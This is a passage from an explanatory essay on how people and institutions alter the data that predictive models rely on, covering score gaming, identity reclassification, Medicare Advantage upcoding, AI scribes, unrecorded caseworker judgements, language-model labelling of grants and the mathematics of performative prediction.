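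In the combined results for income, a test of intelligence and overall phone activity, the standard rule's average error rose from $4.00 when people could not see the rule to $4.93 when they could, an increase of 23 per cent. The alternative rule, designed to withstand manipulation, had an average error of $4.31 when people could see it. By this estimate, publishing the alternative rule leads to about 8 per cent more error than keeping the standard rule secret.

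Those figures come from only 216 to 252 weeks of individual behaviour for each rule and condition. Even before anyone had a reason to cheat, phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income. The average prediction error was also larger than the average payment of about $3. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people game a score than of whether lenders should rely on one.

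The researchers also estimated that a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability could change their phone use 2.5 times as easily as someone at the 10th. A lender whose rule was easy to game would partly be rewarding this skill.

Few offices could run an experiment like this before choosing a formula. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also estimated the costs from hypothetical survey questions. They predicted that if people could see the income rule, the standard version would have an error of $3.88, compared with $3.64 for a rule based on the survey answers and $3.59 for one based on the experiment. These are simulated results for a single rule, but they suggest an office could get much of the benefit by asking people what they would do.

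Participants who could not see the formula had to guess the app's criteria. People also seem to share an idea of what criteria AI uses in general. Jonas Görgen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse ran twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants, and the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) reports that people systematically changed their behaviour when AI assessed them. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), they tried to appear more analytical and less intuitive because they believed AI values this most.

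The number of studies makes it fairly convincing that applicants present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI will assess them. But an applicant who mentions spreadsheets instead of hunches has not become more analytical, and the particular model may not reward spreadsheets at all. The belief that AI favors analytical applicants could also fade as people learn more about these systems. Applicants can change what they write as soon as they hear about the AI, so an employer's model trained on applications written for human recruiters may receive a different kind of application from its first day.

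### Claiming another caste or race

Some people change the category they claim to belong to. In British-ruled Punjab, the Alienation of Land Act of 1901 used caste to restrict who could buy land. Cassan explains that it created a category of "agricultural" castes, whose members also had access to land that the government distributed. A family outside these castes could gain a lot by claiming to belong to one.

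Cassan (2013), in *Identity Based Policies and Identity Manipulation*, looked for such claims in the censuses from 1881 to 1921. The basic method, a double difference, compares how different groups' growth changed after the law. Suppose a favoured caste grew by 8 per cent in the decade before the law and 12 per cent in the decade after, while growth in an excluded caste fell from 8 to 4 per cent. The first caste's growth rose by 4 percentage points and the second's fell by 4, so the double difference is 8 points. A triple difference adds another comparison, for example with places where the law gave people less reason to switch.

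The published version, *Identity based policies and identity manipulation*, estimates that 7.5 per cent of the people who had a reason to change their caste claim did so within 20 years. As a result, between 3.9 and 8.2 per cent of the land the government distributed went to people the policy was not meant to benefit. Cassan reports ruling out other explanations for the shift, but inferred the switching from changes in the size of whole castes, without following families from one census to the next.

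*America's Churning Races* (Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues, 2014) links individuals' answers in the 2000 US census to their answers in 2010. In the published version, about 9.8 million of the 162 million people in the data, or 6.1 per cent, had a different race or Hispanic origin response in 2010. Few of them probably had a reason to switch similar to a Punjabi farmer's.

The figures of 6.1 and 7.5 per cent are not directly comparable. If 100 people leave a group and 100 others join it, a study of totals finds no change, while a study of linked answers counts 200 changes. The Punjab figure may therefore leave out many people who moved in opposite directions. The American result also shows that millions of people give different answers when there is little to gain, so an official who treated every changed answer as attempted fraud would accuse many innocent people.

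Some of the American changes may not have come from the people themselves. del Valle (2014), in *Millions swap ethnicity in Census forms*, notes that the questionnaire's design changed between the two censuses, which may explain part of the difference. One person often fills in the form for a whole household, so a daughter's recorded race may change because her father answered in 2000 and her mother in 2010. Liebler and colleagues also describe the linked data as non-representative, so 6.1 per cent is not a reliable estimate for the whole country.

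These changes can still matter a great deal for a small group. For decades, each census has shown the American Indian and Alaska Native population growing substantially faster than expected. In *Dynamics of Race*, Liebler, Bhaskar and Rastogi (2014) examine the people who joined, left or stayed in this category between 2000 and 2010, and they think changes in how people report their race played an important part in the growth. A planner who attributed all the growth to births might build more schools than are needed. The group's average income or illness rate could also change because its membership had changed, even if nobody's income or health had.

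### A label with no official consequence

People may also take a classification as information about themselves. Massachusetts gives pupils a score on state tests and one of four labels: advanced, proficient, needs improvement or failing (Harvard Graduate School of Education, *Testing, Testing*). In *How Performance Information Affects Human-Capital Investment Decisions*, Papay, Murnane and Willett (2011) studied whether the label affected pupils' later decisions when it had no official consequence.

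The researchers used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. If "advanced" begins at 80 points, pupils who score 79 and 80 receive different labels, even though a single lucky guess could account for the difference in their scores. If pupils just above the cutoff later go to college noticeably more often than pupils just below it, the label is the likely reason.

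Among low-income pupils in cities, a more positive label had a lasting effect on decisions about going to college. The effect was mostly among pupils who had said before the test that they did not plan to attend a four-year college. Papay and colleagues think pupils use the label to update their beliefs about themselves, and that those with less settled expectations have more to learn from it. This fits the result well, since a pupil who has always expected to go to college has little reason to change her plans over one test.

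College attendance is a more convincing outcome than another answer on a form, because it requires pupils to do something rather than just describe themselves. But the design can't show why the label affected what they did. Pupils may have come to see themselves differently, or parents and teachers may have seen the label and treated them differently. For example, a teacher might encourage an "advanced" pupil to apply and say nothing to a similar pupil without that label. The result also applies only to pupils close to a cutoff, so it is not evidence of what would happen if a school gave everyone a better label.

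Suppose a developer later uses these files to train a model to predict who will go to college. The labels would be useful features, partly because they helped bring about that outcome. If a state later renamed its labels or moved the cutoffs, the model might become less accurate, even if the state's pupils were just as good at mathematics.

### Staying out of the records

Some people respond by avoiding the organisations that keep records. In *Surveillance and System Avoidance* (2014), the sociologist Sarah Brayne studied this among Americans who had been in contact with the police or the courts. She notes that a quarter of American adults, about 47 million people, had a record with a criminal justice agency. The police stopped 5.5 million people in 2008, excluding routine traffic stops, and released most without charge.

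Brayne found that people who had been in contact with the criminal justice system dealt less with hospitals, banks, employers and schools, which all keep formal records, but were no less likely to take part in religious or volunteer groups. This difference supports her view that they were avoiding records, because people who had simply become withdrawn would probably have avoided both. But arrests are not random. A man who has lost his job and his insurance may be more likely to meet the police and less likely to visit a doctor, even if he has no fear of records.

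*Race, space, and surveillance* (Remster and Kramer, 2018) tested the idea with a national survey that followed adolescents into adulthood. It found that avoidance was not specific to men of colour, contrary to the original theory. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that avoidance tended to be stronger in neighbourhoods where most residents belonged to minorities. People whom the police had stopped were also more likely to attend political rallies or contact government officials, so being stopped may make people less likely to appear in hospital records but more likely to appear in politicians' records.

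Missing records can lead a model to rate people as better off than they are. If a man with diabetes stops seeing doctors after an arrest, a model that predicts health spending will underestimate his needs, as one such model did for patients with worse access to care.

Researchers have started to ask whether other agencies have the same effect. In *Surveilling system exposure and parental institutional disengagement*, Dwyer Emory and Sementilli (2025) study parents' contact with child-support enforcement and child protective services as well as the criminal justice system. They see strong theoretical reasons to expect similar avoidance with the first two, since these agencies also watch families and can punish them.

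Hospital records are a less reliable check on child-welfare models if investigations make parents afraid to take an injured child to hospital, because injury admissions will then fall even though the child is no safer. This fear probably does not explain the fall in admissions in the Colorado trial, because teams that had the risk score did not investigate more children overall. The same fall would be much harder to interpret in a county where a new model led to many more investigations.

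### Changed people and changed answers

The Indonesian result is the most secure of these because the researchers assigned the questions at random and could check the answers against sales, but the effect was small and short-lived. The Nairobi experiment leaves little doubt that people will change a behaviour that is easy to change when someone pays them, but it provides much weaker evidence of how they respond to a complete score. Large surveys provide consistent evidence of system avoidance, but no experiment has separated the effect of fearing records from the effects of the other troubles that come with an arrest.

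Participants in Nairobi who earned money for texting sent more texts, and their phones recorded this correctly, but the extra texts were not a sign that they had become richer. A lender checking its data would find every entry accurate, even though a text no longer meant what it had when the lender trained its model.

Answers about caste and race are harder still to check, because there are no sales figures to compare them with. Suppose a woman learns that her grandmother was Native American and ticks a second race box on the 2010 census. Her answer has changed, and perhaps her idea of who she is, but her ancestry has not. The census records only the answer. In Punjab, a family might have claimed a false caste on the census while its neighbours knew the real one. But if the family kept up the claim until its neighbours and grandchildren believed it, a later census would have been right to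 record it.

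## How officials and institutions change the records

Some Colombian families' answers were falsified to get them under the cutoff for health insurance. Staff can also change records without writing anything untrue. They have a reason to look harder for people who fit a category that brings in money, and they may leave a category out of the file if it causes trouble. A model trained on any of these records can find a trend even if the people have not changed.

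### Paying insurers by diagnosis

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays private insurers a fixed amount per member to cover their care. By 2025, 55 per cent of eligible people had chosen a private plan, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

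If the government paid insurers the same amount for every member, they would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. As KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) explains, the government therefore pays more for members it expects to cost more, which is called risk adjustment. A formula predicts each member's cost from age, sex and other basic facts, plus the diagnosis codes that the insurer submits, and the payment rises with the resulting risk score.

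MedPAC illustrates this with an 80-year-old man in 2022. The insurer receives $6,726 a year for his age and sex and $1,284 for his uncomplicated diabetes, a total of $8,010. If the insurer also records that he has vascular disease, the payment rises by $3,620 to $11,630, though his arteries are the same whether or not the insurer records it. Recording one more of the 20 most common groups of diagnoses adds about $3,400 a year on average.

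To find these diagnoses, insurers arrange health assessments for their members and pay staff to search old medical notes for conditions that nobody has submitted (chart review). Traditional Medicare does neither, and most doctors in it are paid by the procedure, so they have little reason to list every condition a patient has.

Some of the extra codes are fraudulent. But the government would pay too much even if all of them were true, because it fits the formula to traditional Medicare's incomplete records. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients have a disease that adds $5,000 a year to their costs, and doctors in traditional Medicare record only half of the cases, more or less at random. The 100 unrecorded patients cost an extra $500,000, which the formula spreads over the 900 people without the code. It therefore adds about $556 to everyone's predicted cost and $4,444 for the code itself.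 For traditional Medicare, this gives the right total:

1,000 × $556 + 100 × $4,444 ≈ $1 million

An insurer with 1,000 equally healthy members that records all 200 cases would receive about $1.44 million for a disease that costs $1 million to treat. An auditor who checked its codes against patients' notes would find nothing wrong.

### Sicker patients or fuller files

Researchers call the tendency to record more diagnoses for similar people "coding intensity". To measure it, they have to estimate which diagnoses an insurer's members would have had on record under traditional Medicare. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimate that private plans' members have risk scores 6 to 16 per cent higher than they would have had under traditional Medicare. They used data on whole counties, which helps to separate differences in recording from differences in health. Switching from traditional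 Medicare to a private plan doesn't make a county's population sicker, so if the county's average risk score rises as more people switch, the rise probably comes from how diagnoses are recorded.

MedPAC compares members of private plans with people in traditional Medicare of the same age and sex, who also match on whether they qualify for Medicaid (the programme for people with low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. It assumes that the two groups are equally ill on average and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. By this method, private plans' scores were 17 per cent too high in 2023 and 14 per cent too high in 2024, and MedPAC projects 10 per cent for 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, cuts all private plans' scores by 5.9 per cent to compensate. This leaves them about 4 per cent too high:

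1.10 × (1 − 0.059) ≈ 1.04

MedPAC projects that the remaining 4 per cent will cost $22 billion in 2026, out of $615 billion in payments to the plans. It estimates that the government will overpay by a further $57 billion because people who join private plans tend to cost less than others with the same score. The government would overpay this $57 billion even if insurers recorded diagnoses exactly as traditional Medicare does.

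The industry disputes these figures. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memorandum for the industry's Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that put coding intensity at 1.5 to 2 per cent. MedPAC's estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal health, because its method would count real illness as coding if private plans had sicker members. MedPAC tested additional ways of matching the two groups and found that they made little difference. Some studies using other methods have produced slightly higher estimates than MedPAC's. One, by Jacobs and Layton, followed people who had switched from traditional Medicare and put the excess at 18.6 per cent in 2021.

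A study by Oseran and colleagues, described by MedPAC, made a more direct check by using laboratory tests and medical notes to measure how common several conditions were. After allowing for age and sex, obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. Yet another study found that, in the data that determine payments, private plans recorded obesity 96 per cent more often and moderately severe kidney disease 56 per cent more often. For these two conditions, the records seem to differ much more than the patients do. Diabetes, however, really was more common in private plans, so the two groups are not equally ill in every respect.

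### The regulator changes the formula

CMS began to reduce private plans' scores in 2010, by 3.41 per cent. Congress later set a minimum reduction, which reached about 5.9 per cent in 2018. CMS may reduce scores by more than the minimum but has never done so.

A uniform cut is unfair to insurers that code less. In 2024, about half of the organisations MedPAC examined, with 16 per cent of the members, had less excess coding than the cut allowed for, so they lost money. At eight others, scores were more than 20 per cent above those in traditional Medicare. Higher scores also help insurers compete. MedPAC gives a hypothetical example of plans whose members cost the same to treat. A plan with an average score of 0.97 has $15 per member per month to spend on extras such as dental care or lower premiums. If it records more diagnoses and raises its score to 1.03, it has $52, slightly more than a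 plan with the top quality rating and a score of 0.97. An insurer that prefers not to search for diagnoses may therefore lose members to one that does. In November 2026, CMS proposed a $100 billion cut to the payments that depend on quality ratings, which could make coding matter even more by comparison, though Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *CMS proposes $100B cut to Medicare Advantage star ratings pay*, expects litigation.

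CMS has also changed which codes bring in money. The private plans that coded most aggressively recorded angina, a kind of chest pain, 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did, and CMS removed it from the formula. The formula had three categories of diabetes based on complications, and insurers received less for diabetes without complications. Private plans recorded that kind less often than traditional Medicare and the complicated kinds far more often, so CMS gave all three the same value. CMS phased in these changes between 2024 and 2026 as part of a new version of the formula. MedPAC estimated that using the new version for all payments in 2024 would have cut coding intensity from about 18 per cent to 9.

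Insurers no longer have a financial reason to look for a code once CMS removes it from the formula, though the code stays in patients' files. A developer with records from before and after the change might see angina become less common among patients in private plans after 2024 and attribute the decline to better treatment. Insurers may also start looking for other conditions. An earlier version of the formula also dropped codes that private plans used heavily, yet MedPAC found that coding intensity grew faster between 2014 and 2015, when CMS introduced that version.

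From 2027, CMS will no longer count most diagnoses from chart reviews unless the insurer can link them to a particular visit or other contact with the patient (*2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement*, 2026). CMS expects this to lower payments by 1.53 per cent. In comments on the proposal published by the Brookings Institution, Fiedler (2026) notes that unlinked reviews had raised average scores by about 1.8 per cent as of 2021. CMS therefore seems to assume that insurers will recover few of the excluded diagnoses by other means. They could recover more, since an insurer that finds kidney disease in an old note can ask the patient's doctor to record it at the next appointment. CMS also expects the underlying trend in coding to raise scores by 2.5 per cent in 2027, which is more than the expected reduction from the new rule.

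Social scientists have two names for this pattern. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once an authority relies on it for control. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more heavily people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. A school district that received extra money for every pupil with a disability code would face the same pressure. In traditional Medicare's records, where a diagnosis usually earns the doctor nothing, the link between a code and a patient's costs still holds reasonably well. The link is weaker in the records of private Medicare plans, where a code may be present because someone searched for it.

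CMS still fits the formula to traditional Medicare patients' diagnoses from 2018 and their spending in 2019. It proposed newer data for 2027 but decided to wait, to give insurers time to adjust to the last change. Congress also anticipated a formula fitted to the private plans' own records. This would bring total payments closer to costs but could underpay insurers that code carefully. Suppose 100 members have a disease that costs $5,000 a year, and insurers also give the diagnosis code to 100 people whose illness is too mild to cost anything. A formula fitted to these records would set the payment for the code at $2,500. An insurer that had recorded only the serious cases would receive half of what they cost, and would have a reason to start recording the mild ones.

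### Software that listens to the appointment

Many American doctors now use an AI scribe, software that listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. Doctors adopt it largely to save time, but sellers increasingly advertise that it raises income. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, warn that this could lead to a "coding arms race" between healthcare providers and payers. They cite Riverside Health in Virginia, where the number of diagnoses per visit that count towards risk scores rose by 14 per cent, according to the company that supplied the scribe. At a Texas cancer practice, documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit.

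The number of recorded diagnoses can rise without anyone exaggerating. Busy doctors often leave old conditions out of their notes, and software that drafts notes from the conversation can include the kidney disease a patient mentions. This helps the patient if it leads to earlier treatment, but the old illness may look new in the data. A model that uses the date of each first diagnosis, as Delphi-2M does, could treat her kidney disease as having begun in the month her clinic bought the software.

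Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, provide better evidence on billing. They compared 698 doctors who used an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco with 867 who did not, before and after the first group started. They measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to set doctors' fees. The doctors with scribes billed 1.81 more units a week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor, and insurers did not reject their claims more often. They also had 0.80 more appointments a week, so part of the increase probably reflects extra work. The doctors chose whether to use a scribe, and the study cannot distinguish accurate billing from exaggeration.

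Larger changes have appeared at six health systems that adopted scribes. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* reports that between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the higher levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for existing patients. The company thinks better documentation is the likely explanation. Scribes only spread widely towards the end of that period, so they are unlikely to account for the whole increase.

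According to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, an insurers' association analysed tens of thousands of maternity cases and found a significant increase in codes for a serious anaemia caused by blood loss. Many of the patients never had a transfusion or other suitable treatment. Diagnoses without the usual treatment are stronger evidence of exaggeration than a rise in diagnoses alone, although they don't establish that scribes were responsible. Insurers have an interest in the result because they pay the hospitals' bills. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the American Hospital Association rejects the accusation and points to lawsuits and official reports about upcoding by the insurers themselves.

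The San Francisco and six-system figures measure how much doctors bill for a visit, not what scribes have done to Medicare Advantage risk scores, which depend on the diagnoses doctors record. A scribe could affect either. The doctor or hospital earns more from a higher-level visit, but the payment for an extra diagnosis goes to the insurer, and the doctor gains only if their contract shares it.

In October 2025, the insurer Cigna responded by starting to reduce many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly supported the level billed. Dai and colleagues expect insurers and regulators to offset most of the gains eventually by lowering rates for everyone. A small clinic that never bought a scribe could then earn less for the same work, and might have to buy one to recover the lost income.

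### What Danish caseworkers don't write down

Staff may also keep information out of the record. *We Would Never Write That Down* (Petersen, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) studied a Danish job centre where caseworkers had to put each unemployed person on welfare into one of two "match groups". Group 2.2 (now 6.2) was for people ready to work, and group 2.3 (now 6.3) was for people who first needed help to become employable. Many people fitted neither description because they were too unwell for a normal job but could not document that they would never be able to work.

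The caseworkers dealt with this by informally dividing group 2.3 into "light" and "heavy" cases. A case was light if they expected the person to manage a part-time job, or perhaps become ready for work with the right support, and heavy if the person's health, behaviour and other circumstances made this unrealistic. The distinction helped staff decide how to handle a case, but the official files recorded everyone in the group as 2.3.

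The caseworkers could have put the distinction into words, but they had moral reasons for leaving it out of the records. Calling someone "heavy" was partly a judgement of character, which a caseworker reached in a particular situation and might later revise. In an official file, it would look like a settled fact about the person. One caseworker admitted that the word "really doesn't sound very nice".

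Job centres in the Copenhagen region already use software to predict who is at risk of long-term unemployment. A model trained on the official groups would miss a distinction that caseworkers consider important. A developer can ask for a finer code with most coarse categories, but here staff might leave a new "heavy" box empty or tick "light" for nearly everyone, and the model would learn from a field that meant very little. If staff did fill it in honestly, the next caseworker might see the tick before meeting the person and offer less help.

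Petersen and colleagues describe a single job centre, and staff elsewhere may have fewer scruples about what they record. At this one, however, better software would not be enough to get everything useful recorded. A manager who wants the missing information would have to persuade caseworkers that recording it will not harm the people they are trying to help.

### When a language model assigns the category

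Some records have no category until someone reads and classifies them. American foundations and grant-making charities list their grants on tax returns, with the amount and a short description such as "General support" or "Cancer research", but the form has no box for research. To find out how much of this money universities receive for research, someone has to read the descriptions and decide which grants count as research. Language models now make this possible for very large files.

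*Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) examines how totals vary when different systems label the same records. It uses 799,675 grants to American colleges and universities, worth $126.4 billion, for the tax years 2020 to 2024. Many grants had identical descriptions, so there were only 121,070 different texts. Three language models and a simpler program based on fixed rules labelled all the texts, following the same written instructions. The total for research ranged from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion, depending on which system labelled the texts. The three language models disagreed on 20 per cent of the texts, but these accounted for only 11 per cent of the money.

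Three people independently labelled a sample of 651 texts according to whether each one named research. They all agreed on 77 per cent of the texts, then discussed the other 152 and agreed on a label for each. Using one person's original labels instead of another's could change the estimated total by $3.93 billion, more than the full gap between the machines' estimates. The labels differed partly because the texts are so short. A grant for "General support" may well have paid for a laboratory, but the agreed labels record only what is written in the description.

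Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks. All three differed from the agreed human answer on 3.8 per cent of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2 per cent expected if their mistakes had been independent. An office that accepted a label whenever three models agreed would therefore accept many more shared mistakes than it might expect.

The human sample can still correct the total. Let dᵢ be the money attached to text i, and let fᵢ be 1 if the machine calls it research and 0 if not. For a text in the sample, yᵢ is the human answer in the same form, and πᵢ is the chance that the text had of entering the sample. The corrected total is

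Σ dᵢfᵢ + Σ dᵢ(yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ

where the first sum covers all the texts and the second only the sample. Suppose a machine counts $100 million as research, and people check a random tenth of the texts. They find that it wrongly included $2 million and missed $0.5 million. Each checked text stands for ten, so the correction is 10 × (0.5 − 2), or −$15 million, and the new total is $85 million. When Koomullil applied corrections of this kind to eight sets of machine predictions, their totals came within $0.4 billion of one another. The estimate using the agreed human labels was $13.49 billion.

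Choosing carefully which texts people read also helps. In a simulated review of 100 texts, one method favoured texts for large grants that the machine was likely to have got wrong. Its typical error in the total was 42 per cent smaller than that of a method that favoured texts by grant size alone.

These methods improve the total but leave most individual labels unchanged, because nobody has read the texts outside the sample. If an office saves the labels in its database, it also saves any errors in them. For example, 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion have only the word "Education" as their description. All the human and machine readers sensibly labelled it as not research. If an office had accepted the opposite label, it would have roughly doubled the research total and put the same mistake in 45,082 records.

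Suppose a developer later uses that database to train a new classifier. Unless the office noted where the labels came from, as Benthall and Haynes recommend for racial categories, the developer can't tell which ones a person chose. Developers usually hold back a random sample of the records for testing, so copies of the same description will probably end up in both the training data and the test. The test will then score the new model as correct when it repeats the old model's mistakes.

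## The mathematics of retraining on people who react

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because people would react to any forecast published with enough authority and make it wrong. An office that bases decisions on a model and then retrains it on the results has a similar problem each time it retrains. Researchers have since worked out some of the conditions under which this process settles down, and what it settles on.

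### Forecasts that come true after publication

The first formal answers to Morgenstern appeared in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a short version of the 1954 argument. Let ŷ be a published forecast between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows it, also between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. A forecast of 0 can't be too high, and a forecast of 1 can't be too low. If R is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one forecast must equal the outcome it produces.

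Suppose some voters turn against whichever party is ahead, so that a party forecast to win a share ŷ wins 0.6 − 0.2ŷ. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60 per cent, the party will get 48 per cent, whereas a published forecast of 50 per cent will be exactly right.

Without continuity there may be no such forecast. If every driver avoids a bridge when the forecast chance of a jam is 50 per cent or more, and uses it otherwise, any single forecast will be wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, lets the forecaster randomise. If the forecaster announces 49 per cent on a random half of days and 50 per cent on the rest, jams occur on half of days, so forecasts and outcomes nearly agree on average, though each day's forecast is badly off. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always efficiently find randomised predictions that match outcomes on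 average, both overall and within groups chosen in advance.

Such predictions may still be useless. Imagine a school so influential that whatever chance of graduating it announces for a pupil becomes the pupil's real chance. If it announces 50 per cent for everyone, half will graduate and the forecast will be calibrated, but it will not show which pupils will graduate. Its average squared error will be 0.25, the highest any announcement could produce. A forecast of 100 per cent for everyone would also come true, with an error of zero.

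### The distribution map

Machine learning researchers had mostly ignored this problem until 2020, when Perdomo and three colleagues introduced performative prediction. They replaced the single forecast with a model that makes a prediction about each person. As before, θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. For each θ the office might deploy, the distribution map D gives D(θ), the mix of features and outcomes the office will then see in the population.

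Sensitivity, written ε, measures how strongly the data respond. Take two models, θ and φ, and ask how far one would have to change people's records, on average, to turn the data from the first into the data from the second. Statisticians call the smallest such amount the Wasserstein distance, W. The map has sensitivity ε if, for every pair of models,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε‖θ − φ‖

where ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the models' numbers. If ε is zero, nobody reacts and the problem is ordinary machine learning.

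Let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of model θ on data D. The performative risk is the error a model has once people have reacted to it:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible performative risk. A performatively stable model, θₛ, only needs to have the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces, D(θₛ). To test for stability, an office can collect new data, retrain, and see whether it gets the same model. Testing for optimality is much harder, because the office needs to know how people would have reacted to models it never used.

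### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The number γ measures how sharply the data determine the best model. The curve of average error against θ must bend upwards by at least γ everywhere (strong convexity). If the bottom of the curve were flat, a slight change in the data could move its lowest point a long way. The number β limits how much each record matters. Changing a record by one unit may change the slope of the error curve by at most β (smoothness). So retraining converges if people's reactions are weak compared with how sharply the data determine the best model.

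The proof compares what happens after an office deploys θ and after it deploys φ. The resulting data differ by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slopes of the two error curves differ by at most βε‖θ − φ‖ at any point. The retrained model is at the bottom of its bowl, where the slope is zero. Since the slope changes by at least γ per unit of distance, the two bottoms can't be further apart than βε‖θ − φ‖/γ. Writing G(θ) for the model that retraining produces after θ, this means

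‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖

When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining leaves a stable model unchanged, so every other model moves towards it. If εβ/γ = 1/4, each round leaves at most a quarter of the previous distance to the stable model.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the guarantee fails if any of the three conditions is missing. The same threshold applies to an office that adjusts its model slightly after each new record, provided the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate and the records are not too erratic. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that an office can also collect more records between deployments. It then has to change the live model less often, but needs more data overall.

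### A school district retrains

Go back to the school district that predicts which pupils will have a specialist assistant next year. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that half the pupils have an autism code (X = 1), half do not (X = −1), and the model uses nothing else. It predicts that a pupil's chance of an assistant is 1/2 + θX. Officials see the prediction and lean towards it, so the real chance is

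1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the difference the code would make without a model, and ε is how far officials follow the model. If μ = 0.1, ε = 0.25 and the model predicts no difference (θ = 0), 60 per cent of pupils with the code get an assistant, compared with 40 per cent of the others.

Retraining sets θ to match the latest files, so the new θ is 0.1 + 0.25 times the old one. Starting from 0, this gives 0.1, then 0.125, then 0.131, and the sequence approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.25) = 0.133. With squared error, both γ and β equal 2 in this example, so retraining always converges for any ε below 1.

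| Model | θ | Predicted gap | Real gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2500 |
| After one retraining | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.2350 |
| After two | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.2328 |
| Stable model | 0.133 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.2322 |
| Optimal model | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model predicts a gap of 0.40 between the two groups when the real gap is 0.30, and yet it has a lower error than the stable model, which gets the gap exactly right. To see why, write a for μ + εθ, so that the real chances are 1/2 + a and 1/2 − a. The average squared error is then

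(1/4 − a²) + (a − θ)²

The first part is the error that would remain even if the model knew every pupil's chance exactly, because a pupil with a 60 per cent chance of getting an assistant either gets one or doesn't. The second part is the penalty for predicting the wrong chance. The first part shrinks as the chances move away from 50 per cent, so exaggerating the gap between the two groups makes the outcomes easier to predict by leading officials to treat the groups more differently.

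At the stable model the penalty is zero, and because it is squared, a small exaggeration adds hardly anything to it. Raising θ by 0.01 adds about 0.00006 to the penalty but takes about 0.0007 off the first part. Raising θ further keeps lowering the sum of the two until θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2.

An analyst who examined the district's files at that point would probably object that the model predicts a 70 per cent chance of getting an assistant for pupils with the code, when only 65 per cent get one. Correcting this by setting θ to 0.15 would cut the error on the existing files from 0.2300 to 0.2275. But once officials reacted to the corrected model, its error would be 0.2313, higher than before the correction. Further retraining would take the district back to the stable model.

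### Learning and steering

There are therefore two ways to lower the error. A developer can learn more about people as they are, or can lower the error by changing the people, which is called steering. If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a replacement θ is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on current data, which learning reduces. The bracket is the change in its error once people react. When the district replaces its stable model with the optimal one, the error on current data rises from 0.2322 to 0.2367. People's reaction then lowers the error by 0.0067, to 0.2300.

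Steering can happen without anyone intending it. The first retrained model, θ = 0.1, has an error of 0.2400 on its training files and 0.2350 after deployment. A manager could easily credit the developers with the improvement, but the error fell because the outcomes moved towards the predictions.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that when people react strongly, a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model available, even when retraining converges to it. They compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it produces never contradict it. They also find a second threshold for the strength of reactions, γ/(2β). Below it, under a further condition on how the data respond, performative risk is bowl-shaped, so a developer can look for the optimum by moving downhill. Above it, this search may fail.

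In the school example the second threshold is ε = 0.5. Suppose ε is 0.6 and μ is zero, so that without a model the code would make no difference to who gets an assistant. The stable model correctly predicts 50 per cent for everyone, but its error of 0.25 is the highest possible. If the district instead predicts an assistant for every pupil with the code and none for the others, officials will give one to 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second, and the error will fall to 0.20. The district therefore gets the lowest error by creating a difference between two groups that had none, and the error is the same whichever group it favours.

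The effect reverses when officials act against the prediction, for example by using it to find pupils who would otherwise miss out. With μ = 0.1 and ε = −0.5, the stable model has θ = 0.067 and the optimal one has θ = 0.05. The optimal model now understates the gap, predicting 0.10 when the real figure is 0.15, because a larger predicted gap would lead officials to close more of the real one. If officials overreact enough, retraining never converges. With ε = −1.2, θ goes from 0 to 0.1, −0.02, 0.124 and −0.049, so the model keeps changing its prediction of which group is more likely to get an assistant.

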